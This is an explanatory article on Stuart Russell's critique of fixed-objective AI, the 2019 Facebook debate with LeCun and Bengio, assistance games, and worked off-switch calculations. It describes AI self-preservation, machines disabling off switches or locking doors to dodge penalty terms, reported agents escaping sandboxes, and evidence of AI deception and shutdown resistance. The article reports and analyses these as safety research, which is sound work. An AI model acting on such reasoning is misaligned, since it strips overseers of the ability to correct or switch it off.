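# Objections to Stuart Russell's critique of the standard model of AI

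## What is the "standard model" of AI, and what does Russell say is wrong with it?

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's best-known textbook. For more than a decade he has argued that AI, including his own textbook, rests on a mistaken plan, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI. He expects it to fail dangerously as machines become more capable, because the objectives people write down don't quite match what they want. He proposes instead that machines should aim at what people want while remaining unsure what that is. Some critics disagree with his account of the problem, and others with his solution. Following the debate requires a few ideas from decision theory, which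 a small example can introduce.

### Objectives, decisions and expected utility

An objective is whatever a system's builders make it maximise or minimise, such as a reward, a loss or a cost. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a single room that is either dirty or clean. At each step, the robot can run its brush, tip out its dust or wait. Running the brush cleans a dirty room four times in five, and tipping out the dust makes a clean room dirty again. The designer awards one point each time the robot removes dirt. These details fully specify a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the chances of moving between states under each action, and a reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

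The brush sometimes fails, so no policy guarantees a particular score, and it makes sense to compare policies by their average scores. One pass over a dirty floor earns 1 point with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, an average of 0.8 points. This probability-weighted average is the action's expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is.

Suppose the robot starts in a dirty room and has three steps. Under a tidy policy, it brushes until the room is clean and then waits. It earns one point unless the brush fails three times in a row, so its expected total is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. Under a second policy, it tips the dust back out whenever the room is clean, then brushes again. If the first pass works, it has time for another round, which contributes 0.8 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.44. If the first pass fails, one of the next two may still succeed, which adds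 0.2 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.192. The total is 1.632, well above the tidy policy's, and the gap widens with every extra step. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the tidy policy still scores lower. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and no time limit, it scores about 0.98, while the second policy scores about 4.65.

The machine has found the best policy for the reward it had, so it has not malfunctioned. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the dust-dumping robot, without these numbers, from Russell and Norvig's textbook. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with ERR Novaator, the Estonian public broadcaster's science site, Russell recalled that an imaginary vacuum robot was already in the textbook's first edition in the mid-1990s, and admitted that he had still missed the general problem.

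Russell gives the classic argument for maximising expected utility in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book-length statement of the case. In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Russell treats expected utility as a description of behaviour that need not match any internal calculation. Someone who blinks to protect an eye, for example, acts rationally without calculating anything. The theory also does not assume selfishness, since a person's utility can depend mostly on how others fare.

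### The standard model

AI researchers applied this account of rational choice to machines. According to Russell, the field defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to further its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) later wrote more exactly that designers build systems to optimise a "fixed, known objective". The objective is fixed in that nothing the machine observes while running changes what counts as success. It is known in that the machine treats the stated objective as the whole truth about what to aim for, and so has no reason to ask anyone about it.

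The standard model covers many methods. A planning system, such as a route-finder, is given a goal and a cost for each move, and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns from experience a policy with the highest expected total discounted reward; the vacuum cleaner is a simple example. In supervised learning, people supply labelled examples and a loss function, which penalises wrong predictions, and the algorithm looks for the predictor with the lowest expected loss. Control engineers, who work on systems from jumbo jets to insulin pumps, minimise a cost that measures how far a system strays from the behaviour they want. Russell finds the same scheme in operations research and economics.

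In *If We Succeed*, Russell credits the standard model with the programs that beat the world champions at chess and Go, among much else. In a board game, the rules define winning, so a designer can specify the objective completely. Russell therefore treats the standard model as a special case, sound only when people can specify everything relevant that the machine can affect.

### The argument in four claims

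Reduced to its skeleton, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers build AI systems to optimise fixed, known objectives.
2. People cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. A capable machine with a wrong objective does harm and resists correction.
4. Machines should instead be uncertain of the objective and learn it from people.

The first claim is about how developers build AI, and Russell has changed his account of this. In 2022 he wrote that they had made almost all current systems within the standard model. In a November 2026 conference talk, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said the field had pursued rational, goal-achieving behaviour from the late 1950s to about 2020. After that, he said, it "started just imitating human beings", by training systems on enormous quantities of human text and speech. The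 people who produced this material wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and he thinks the systems will probably have the same goals. Earlier that year he had told an interviewer, Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that such systems acquire human-like objectives "for themselves". In *If We Succeed*, by contrast, the dangerous objectives were ones that people had deliberately inserted. By Russell's later account, the first claim therefore describes AI before about 2020 better than it describes the language models developed since.

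Russell's favourite illustration of the second claim is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and found that he could not eat. Midas did want gold, but his wish was wrong because of what it left out. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point about machines in 1960, after watching a checkers program learn to outplay its author. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

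Even a carefully drafted objective can be wrong, because people often do not know what they want until they see the result. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) that anyone asked what an autonomous car should do will answer "collision avoidance". Yet a car that puts this above everything else drives slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, she has often been behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the example of a household robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

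These problems need not matter much while machines are weak. A designer who sees a vacuum cleaner emptying itself on the carpet will switch it off and rewrite the reward. Russell's third claim is about what happens when designers can no longer do this. AI and Faith's review of *Human Compatible* quotes his condition that the standard model works only if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, "or if the machinery can easily be reset". He expects both conditions to become harder to meet as machines grow more capable.

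The claim has two parts, and a critic can accept one without the other. The first is that optimising the wrong objective does damage, and that a better optimiser does more of it. Russell's example is social media, where selection algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. An algorithm can raise click-through by offering people things they like. Russell argues that it can also do so by shifting their tastes until their clicks become easier to predict, and that people with extreme views are more predictable. He also blames these algorithms for a resurgence of fascism, a far larger claim than the mechanism alone can support. The mechanism still shows how a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, can reward an outcome that nobody chose.

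The second half of the criticism is that the machine will resist correction. A machine cannot achieve its objective if someone stops it, so staying switched on becomes an instrumental goal, one that serves another goal. Russell's stock example is a robot whose only task is fetching coffee. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money or computing power. This requires no malice and, Russell says explicitly, no consciousness, only a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly. Russell (2023), testifying before a US Senate subcommittee, described the resulting problem as keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves.

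His fourth claim is the remedy, and it begins with a change of pronoun. Machines should count as beneficial, Russell proposes, to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, where the old definition spoke of theirs. Those objectives are in people and not in the machine, so the machine is bound to be uncertain about them. *Human Compatible* turns this into three principles:

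1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person would rank entire future lives, as if after watching a detailed film of each, not just their tastes in things like pizza. He uses "behaviour" to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, inaction, and the objects and institutions that people have made. He expects a machine built on these principles to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. A small mathematical model called the off-switch game partly supports this expectation.

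### Learning the objective from people

The third principle developed from inverse reinforcement learning, a field Russell helped to found. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward that would make observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is the problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. A program that watches someone walk to the kitchen every morning might infer that the person values coffee highly.

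Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, saw two flaws in relying only on inferring a person's reward from their behaviour. First, a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would, after watching someone make coffee, try to get coffee for itself. They fixed this by giving the robot one constant aim, to maximise reward for the human, which it could pursue better as it learned what that reward was. Second, people who act efficiently are often poor teachers; for example, someone making coffee in a hurry never shows where the spare beans are.

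Their answer was the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what she wants. The robot starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the possible reward functions, and revises it as it watches what the human does. The rules don't make teaching or learning a goal, but both help because the human does better when the robot understands her.

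In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were working only for herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that began with every value of θ equally likely, and assumed she was working only for herself, would learn from the two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. It would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement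 Learning*, found the same kind of deliberate teaching when they solved larger games.

For Russell, the main difference from the standard model is that information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine while it runs. Chatbots are commonly trained differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of how to solve assistance games at scale, criticizes RLHF for giving a model little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goals or to ask a clarifying question.

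### Where the objections fall

Some critics dispute the claim that developers build optimisers of fixed objectives, arguing that deployed systems, especially language models, do not pursue such objectives. Others dispute the second claim and the step from it to the third. They accept that people state their objectives badly, but argue that little follows from this because ordinary engineering finds and corrects bad objectives. In a public argument in 2019, opponents disputed the third claim itself, replying that a machine with a goal need not develop a drive to preserve itself and that safeguards are easy to add.

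Russell's remedy attracts the most objections, several from people who share his fears. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that assistance games are a real improvement but objects that the machine "still optimizes against a fixed model of human preferences", with uncertainty as one of its parameters. A related worry, called fully updated deference, is that a machine that defers only to learn will stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn. Critics of the fourth claim also argue that human behaviour is too poor a guide to what people want, that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that could read them perfectly, and that nobody knows how to build such a machine at a useful scale.

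## What did Russell and his critics argue in 2019?

Several prominent researchers publicly argued with Russell in the autumn of 2019, when *Human Compatible* came out. The exchange began on 26 September, when Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short essay by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and had recently shared the Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for his work on deep learning.

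### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They thought people make this mistake easily because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain social rank. Zador and LeCun defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which must come from elsewhere. In animals, it came from natural selection, which built the urge to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. Because AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, Zador and LeCun concluded that these systems need not have a survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

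Zador and LeCun cited other intelligent animals as evidence that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun did expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they worried about unemployment and inequality. They thought that talk of the Terminator distracted from these dangers.

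Russell accepts Zador and LeCun's main premise, that intelligence does not by itself make a machine ambitious. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an essay adapted from his book for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Russell locates the danger here, because a machine that can pursue any goal can pursue a badly chosen one. Zador and LeCun's Scientific American essay is a good answer to anyone who rejects their premise, but Russell's argument is about the instrumental goals that follow once a machine has any goal at all, which they had not discussed.

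### The argument moves to Facebook

Readers noticed the gap when LeCun posted the essay on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never directly addressed instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals will share intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Olds wrote that a system told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist shutdown because it would interfere with that goal. Russell added that it is easy to write down a small Markov decision process in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee does best by disabling the person who might switch it off. He called this "a simple mathematical observation". Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun,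 asked LeCun what he made of it.

LeCun was annoyed, with some reason, because Russell had told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him "in very simple terms". LeCun replied with five numbered reasons for not worrying and added that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but "ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards".

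### LeCun's five replies

**The drive ends with the task.** LeCun wrote that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its instinct for self-preservation disappears and its owner can turn it off. Nobody in the thread took this up, although Olds's example had already shown the problem with it. LeCun was conceding that the robot has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives, which is all that Russell had claimed. His reply also works only for objectives with an end point. Making as much money as possible has none, and neither does the vacuum cleaner's reward for removing dirt if the robot has no time limit. Giving machines short tasks with a clear end is a sensible design rule, but developers would have to keep to it when much of what their customers want is open-ended.

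**Designers will include safeguards.** LeCun thought someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, such as a penalty for hurting people. He later compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, similarly agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee robot that did not share human values, but asked why we would build one.

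Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute gave two reasons. There are too many caveats for anyone to write each one into an objective, and companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they have made it safe enough. Russell answered more bluntly, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He cited social media systems that maximise clicks and a photo-labelling system that minimised its total error. The photo example refers to Google software that had labelled Black people as gorillas. Under an objective that only adds up errors, such a label can count as no worse than mistaking one dog breed for another.

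The comparison with brakes also assumes foresight. Engineers know in advance that a car will have to stop, but problems with an objective often come from something its designers did not think of. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he disputed that the robot's best plan was to kill anyone. He pointed out that a sufficiently powerful robot could protect its off switch in countless other ways, such as putting a forcefield around it. A penalty for killing would not prevent any of these, and Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. LeCun himself granted later in the thread that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives.

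He also argued that the safeguards would hold because instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? That may well be true of animals, whose drives evolved separately and compete with one another. But an ideal optimiser has no separate drives, so the weight it gives to staying switched on depends on how likely it is to be switched off and how much reward it would then lose.

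**People can add terms later.** LeCun wrote that only a rather incompetent designer would provide no way of adding terms to the objective when unforeseen behaviour appeared. He returned to this point more than any other, and it is the best of the five because it doesn't require anyone to get the objective right first time. He argued that correction should be easier with machines than with people, because parents and lawmakers can influence a person's motives only from outside, while engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that handlers could teach a machine to behave without reprogramming it. He cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as evidence that such correction works, but Russell took it as evidence that the company had chosen the wrong objective to begin with.

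All this requires a machine that lets people change its objective. By Russell's argument, a machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to prevent a change to that objective as to prevent a shutdown, since either would make it achieve its present objective less well. Bengio raised a version of this problem, suggesting that future systems might outwit people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun proposed having equally powerful AI systems set the objectives. He compared these systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks. One network, the generator, produces images or other data, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator.

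Bengio, who knew the technique well, replied that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a discriminator that has stopped learning ends up producing one type of output over and over. A machine trained to satisfy a learned judge of good behaviour could go wrong in a similar way, by settling on whatever the judge mistakenly approves. LeCun's idea needs a judge that improves as fast as the system it judges, and he did not explain how to build one.

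**Machines are physically vulnerable.** LeCun argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs would expose it to attack. A virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. Russell answers a similar point in the Spectrum essay, where he calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response he hears from AI researchers. He replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that, and that people could no more switch it off than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

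Russell's comparison with Go assumes a lot, because both players in Go have the same kinds of move, whereas people start out in control of the power stations and data centres. LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't make anything invulnerable, and a machine only somewhat cleverer than its owners might well lose a physical contest with them. His point is strongest for a robot with a single body and weaker for software that could copy itself onto computers its owners don't know about.

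**A defensive machine would win.** LeCun proposed building a second machine solely to neutralise a rogue one. He claimed that, given similar computing power, it would win every time because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador similarly suggested building protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell found this "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives too. LeCun said he was thinking of police rather than an army, with authority over AI systems, not people.

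Someone would still have to specify which machines count as rogue and what the police machine may do to stop them, which is the problem Russell began with. LeCun's premise about specialised machines is also doubtful. A specialised chess program benefits because the rules of chess limit what its opponent can do. A program meant to stop a general-purpose machine must be ready for anything that machine might try, so it may need to be fairly general itself.

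### Laws, children and oil companies

Several of LeCun's replies relied on the idea that the problem was not new. People have been correcting one another's values for millennia, he wrote. They teach their children how to behave, and they pass laws that give adults a reason not to steal. They also govern "super-human and super-intelligent entities", by which he meant corporations and governments. He made the same case in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he described a legal code as an objective function because it tells people what they may not do and the penalties for doing it. On this view, lawmakers have long experience of designing objectives for the common good. LeCun admitted that the method sometimes fails with corporations and governments, and considered those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

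He also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that nobody designed climate change, which many people regard as an existential or near-existential threat. He described the corporation as a machine for maximising a fixed objective, profit. He said that fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else, and that they "won in the real world" despite losing the academic argument.

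The example works well against the claim that catastrophes need a designer, but less well as a model of AI. Governments have long known that they could tax carbon, so the main obstacle has been the power of the companies, not difficulty in finding the missing term. LeCun could fairly say that this is a problem of law, economics and politics. Russell partly conceded the point when he compared his argument with what economists call externalities, harms that a company's own accounts leave out. He wrote that pollution is fairly easy to measure and tax, unless the polluter is too powerful. Putting a price on manipulating what people want and believe is much harder. He therefore suggested that machines should leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

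### Where Bengio located the disagreement

Bengio tried more than once to summarize the others' positions. He understood LeCun and Zador to think that people would be stupid to build machines without something like Asimov's laws of robotics. He took Russell to fear that some gap would always remain between a machine's objective and human values, and that a powerful enough machine could exploit it, much as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. Zador agreed with much of this summary and accepted that nobody had yet solved the problem of aligning machines with human values. Rossi was more hopeful than Russell that researchers would solve it, through some combination of machine learning and symbolic reasoning. Russell saw "no hope" of solving it by working out the right values in advance and installing them.

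Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not. The figure was Bengio's guess, but it shows how people who agree on a probability can disagree about what to do. By the expected-utility reasoning that Russell starts from, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as the certain death of eight million. LeCun never defended a number. Near the end of the thread, he suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of fixed incentives, that people must therefore be able to update objectives and should do so when harm appears, and that there should be an easy way to train the details. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could change.

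That is a much smaller disagreement than the essay had suggested, and it concerns how much warning people will get. Bengio observed in the last comment of the thread that a mistake about values used to do limited, local damage because the people making it were weak. A more powerful agent can exploit such a mistake more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react. He also worried that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system however good the available safeguards were, a risk the others had barely discussed.

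### Could a superintelligent machine lack common sense?

In the Spectrum essay, Russell answered a longer list of sceptics. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but this has not protected them from us. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought it was more like moving everyone to Mars with no plan for what they would breathe. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety" in advanced societies, and Russell pointed out that such a culture consists of people noticing how things might fail. The same reply could be made to Rossi and LeCun, because engineers do fit brakes, but partly because other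 people have warned them what happens without them.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection in the New York Times that October. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) discussed Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. She doubted that a machine could surpass every human being in general wisdom and social skill and yet lack the common sense to see that nobody had meant that.

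Mitchell's reason was that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest of it. In her view, if people ever build a generally intelligent machine, its objectives will develop along with its other qualities as it takes part in human society, rather than simply being "inserted". Common sense and social judgment will temper how it pursues them. She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons calculate rapidly all the time, but no one can load a grocery bill into them. Mitchell suspected that many apparent flaws of human thought are likewise part of what makes people intelligent, but said she could not prove it.

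Russell had already answered part of this in his reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that people had set, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems very well. They would be "none of its concern", because they involve things people value but had left out of its objective. Similarly, a con artist often understands his victims' wishes better than their friends do, without caring whether those wishes are fulfilled. So the climate machine can read its instructions correctly and know that people want to live, and still have an objective that covers only carbon dioxide.

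This reply addresses the idea that understanding people leads to caring about them, but it is less effective against Mitchell's suggestion that general intelligence will never come with an objective somebody inserted. The orthogonality thesis could be true of all possible minds and still be a poor guide to the ones people build. Language models have since provided some support for her view, because by Russell's later account they acquire human-like objectives that nobody inserted. But common sense has not restrained these systems as reliably as Mitchell expected. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in AI systems, including resistance to shutdown.

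### Where the disputants stand now

LeCun has since developed his safeguards into a design for AI systems that plan their actions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the 2022 version. An "intrinsic cost" module measures the agent's immediate discomfort, which includes damage to itself and any violation of its hard-coded rules. Engineers fix this module in advance, and learning cannot change it. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort so that the agent can keep total discomfort low over the long run. In August 2025 LeCun said the two most important guardrails were submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some simpler rules he would add, including not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

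By Russell's definition this is still the standard model, because the intrinsic cost is fixed. But LeCun now describes guardrails as constraints that the system must obey, which is an improvement on the "safeguard terms" of 2019. A robot that loses 10 points for knocking someone over will do it whenever the quicker route is worth 11, whereas a constraint would rule the route out whatever it was worth. Someone still has to write the constraint, though. A sensor can detect whether a robot's arm is near a person, but nobody has a formula for empathy, or for telling real submission from a convincing show of it. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the design might lead to the kind, controllable AI that LeCun promises, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem about what goes into the intrinsic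 cost.

Bengio, by contrast, has moved toward Russell's position. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he had read Russell's book in 2019 but had not paid much attention to the risk of losing control, because he believed the danger was far off and wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT appeared, he thought about his children's future and changed his mind. He now says that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, which puts him on Russell's side of the dividing line from the Facebook thread.

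Bengio and LeCun argued again in February 2026, about whether AI should have goals. At a summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, as an idealised scientist would, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. In a reply reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended the "exact opposite" of Bengio's plan, a system that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give it, within its guardrails. His diagnosis of language models is hard to reconcile with the 2019 essay, because systems that emulate people can pick up the habits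 of creatures that evolved to survive, even though the systems themselves never evolved.

The two are closer than that exchange suggests. Bengio admitted to Wiblin that he could have explained his idea better, and that an honest predictor can serve as the basis for an agent. Such an agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then act on those estimates. Bengio and his colleagues want to prevent "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They would train the predictor only to explain a fixed body of data, and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Any goals would go into separate code that people can inspect.

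A guardrail would then compare the risk of each output with the risk of withholding it. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%. The difference in natural log-odds is about 0.7, and the system withholds the answer if its designers have set a lower limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that bypasses this check. They have not yet finished a method for preparing the data, and the proof does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor. LeCun and Bengio both want people to choose a machine's goals explicitly, but LeCun would build the whole system around those goals, while Bengio would keep them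 out of the part that works out what is true.

LeCun is no more worried than he was in 2019. In October 2026 he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Earlier that month he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents did not trouble him either, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and had got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable", and perhaps they were. But his 2019 argument assumed that developers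 would not be foolish enough to build powerful systems without proper safeguards, and by his own account a leading developer had now done something close to that.

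## Must a machine with a fixed objective resist being switched off?

Russell told LeCun that the coffee robot's behaviour followed from "a simple mathematical observation", but nobody in the Facebook thread wrote the mathematics down. The mathematics takes only a few lines, and the result depends heavily on details that neither side mentioned.

### The coffee robot's sums

Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. If it sets out at once, its expected score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. If it first disables its off switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee, and its expected score is 1. The best policy therefore includes disabling the switch.

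The robot's gain from preventing a shutdown is always the chance of the shutdown multiplied by the reward it would lose. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell stressed that this chance could be arbitrarily small. If it is one in a million, the gain is only a millionth of a coffee, but nothing else in the objective counts against it. In his version, the robot has a button that switches off the human. The calculation is the same because the objective doesn't include the human's welfare either.

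This proves that a machine can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without any emotion or survival instinct. But the proof covers only one small MDP, and Russell often claims more. In the Spectrum essay, he wrote that machines will have self-preservation among the "subgoals of any objective we do build in", which is too strong. A robot rewarded for switching itself off would have no such subgoal, and even the coffee robot can lose its reason to resist if the details change slightly. If disabling the switch takes one extra step and the designer shrinks later rewards by 10% per step, the delayed coffee is worth 0.90. That is less than the 0.95 the robot can expect if it leaves the switch alone, so it has no reason to disable it. Russell was more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short article in which he expects "a sufficiently capable machine" with a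 fixed objective to defend itself against interference.

### What a safeguard term achieves

LeCun answered that designers could put safeguards into the objective, and in this model a safeguard works. If the designer deducts 0.1 for disabling the switch, the robot's expected value is 0.90 if it disables the switch and 0.95 if it doesn't. Any penalty above 0.05 removes the incentive to disable it. So Russell's calculation does not show that every fixed objective leads to resistance.

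How large the penalty must be, however, depends on how likely a shutdown is. If the owner becomes worried about the robot and the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, setting out at once is worth only 0.80, and disabling the switch, worth 0.90, is again the better choice. A penalty that is just big enough in normal times stops working when people most want to use the switch. The designer can avoid this by making the penalty greater than 1, because the robot can never lose more than one coffee. But no penalty is equally safe for an objective with no upper limit, such as making as much money as possible.

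More seriously, the penalty covers only what the designer listed. Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door behind it, which cuts the chance of a shutdown to 1%.

| What the robot does first | Chance of shutdown | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Disables the switch | 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Locks the kitchen door | 1% | 0 | 0.99 |

A robot that is penalised for disabling its off switch can still lock the door to keep its owner from reaching it. A bigger penalty makes no difference, because the robot was going to leave the switch alone anyway. If the designer also penalises locking the door, the robot may do best by setting out while its owner is on the phone and less likely to intervene. The designer could instead penalise anything that makes a shutdown less likely, but that would include bringing good coffee promptly, since a satisfied owner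 has little reason to switch the robot off. The designer would have to specify which ways of staying switched on are acceptable, and Russell doubts that anyone can specify such things completely in advance.

Perhaps a clever enough machine could work out the list for itself. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post written in response to the 2019 debate, takes LeCun's argument further than he did. It contrasts a simple machine, hard-coded to carry cups, with a general-purpose servant that can act on requests nobody trained it for. The servant has to work out that "fetch the coffee" means bringing enough for one person, in a cup, and that freezing the coffee to avoid spills or downloading a photograph of it won't do. It would be odd if the general principles that led it to these answers also allowed it to kill someone on the way. So it may be hard to build a generally intelligent machine that doesn't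 get "at least some safeguards for free".

This is more precise than Mitchell's appeal to common sense, but commenters on the post found a gap in it. The servant's real objective is to satisfy requests, and fetching coffee is only one way to do that. The servant could understand coffee perfectly and still pursue a faulty version of that objective, for example by breeding creatures that constantly make easy requests. The automatic safeguards would cover the tasks people give the machine, but not necessarily the objective that makes it carry them out.

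### What else is in the robot's world?

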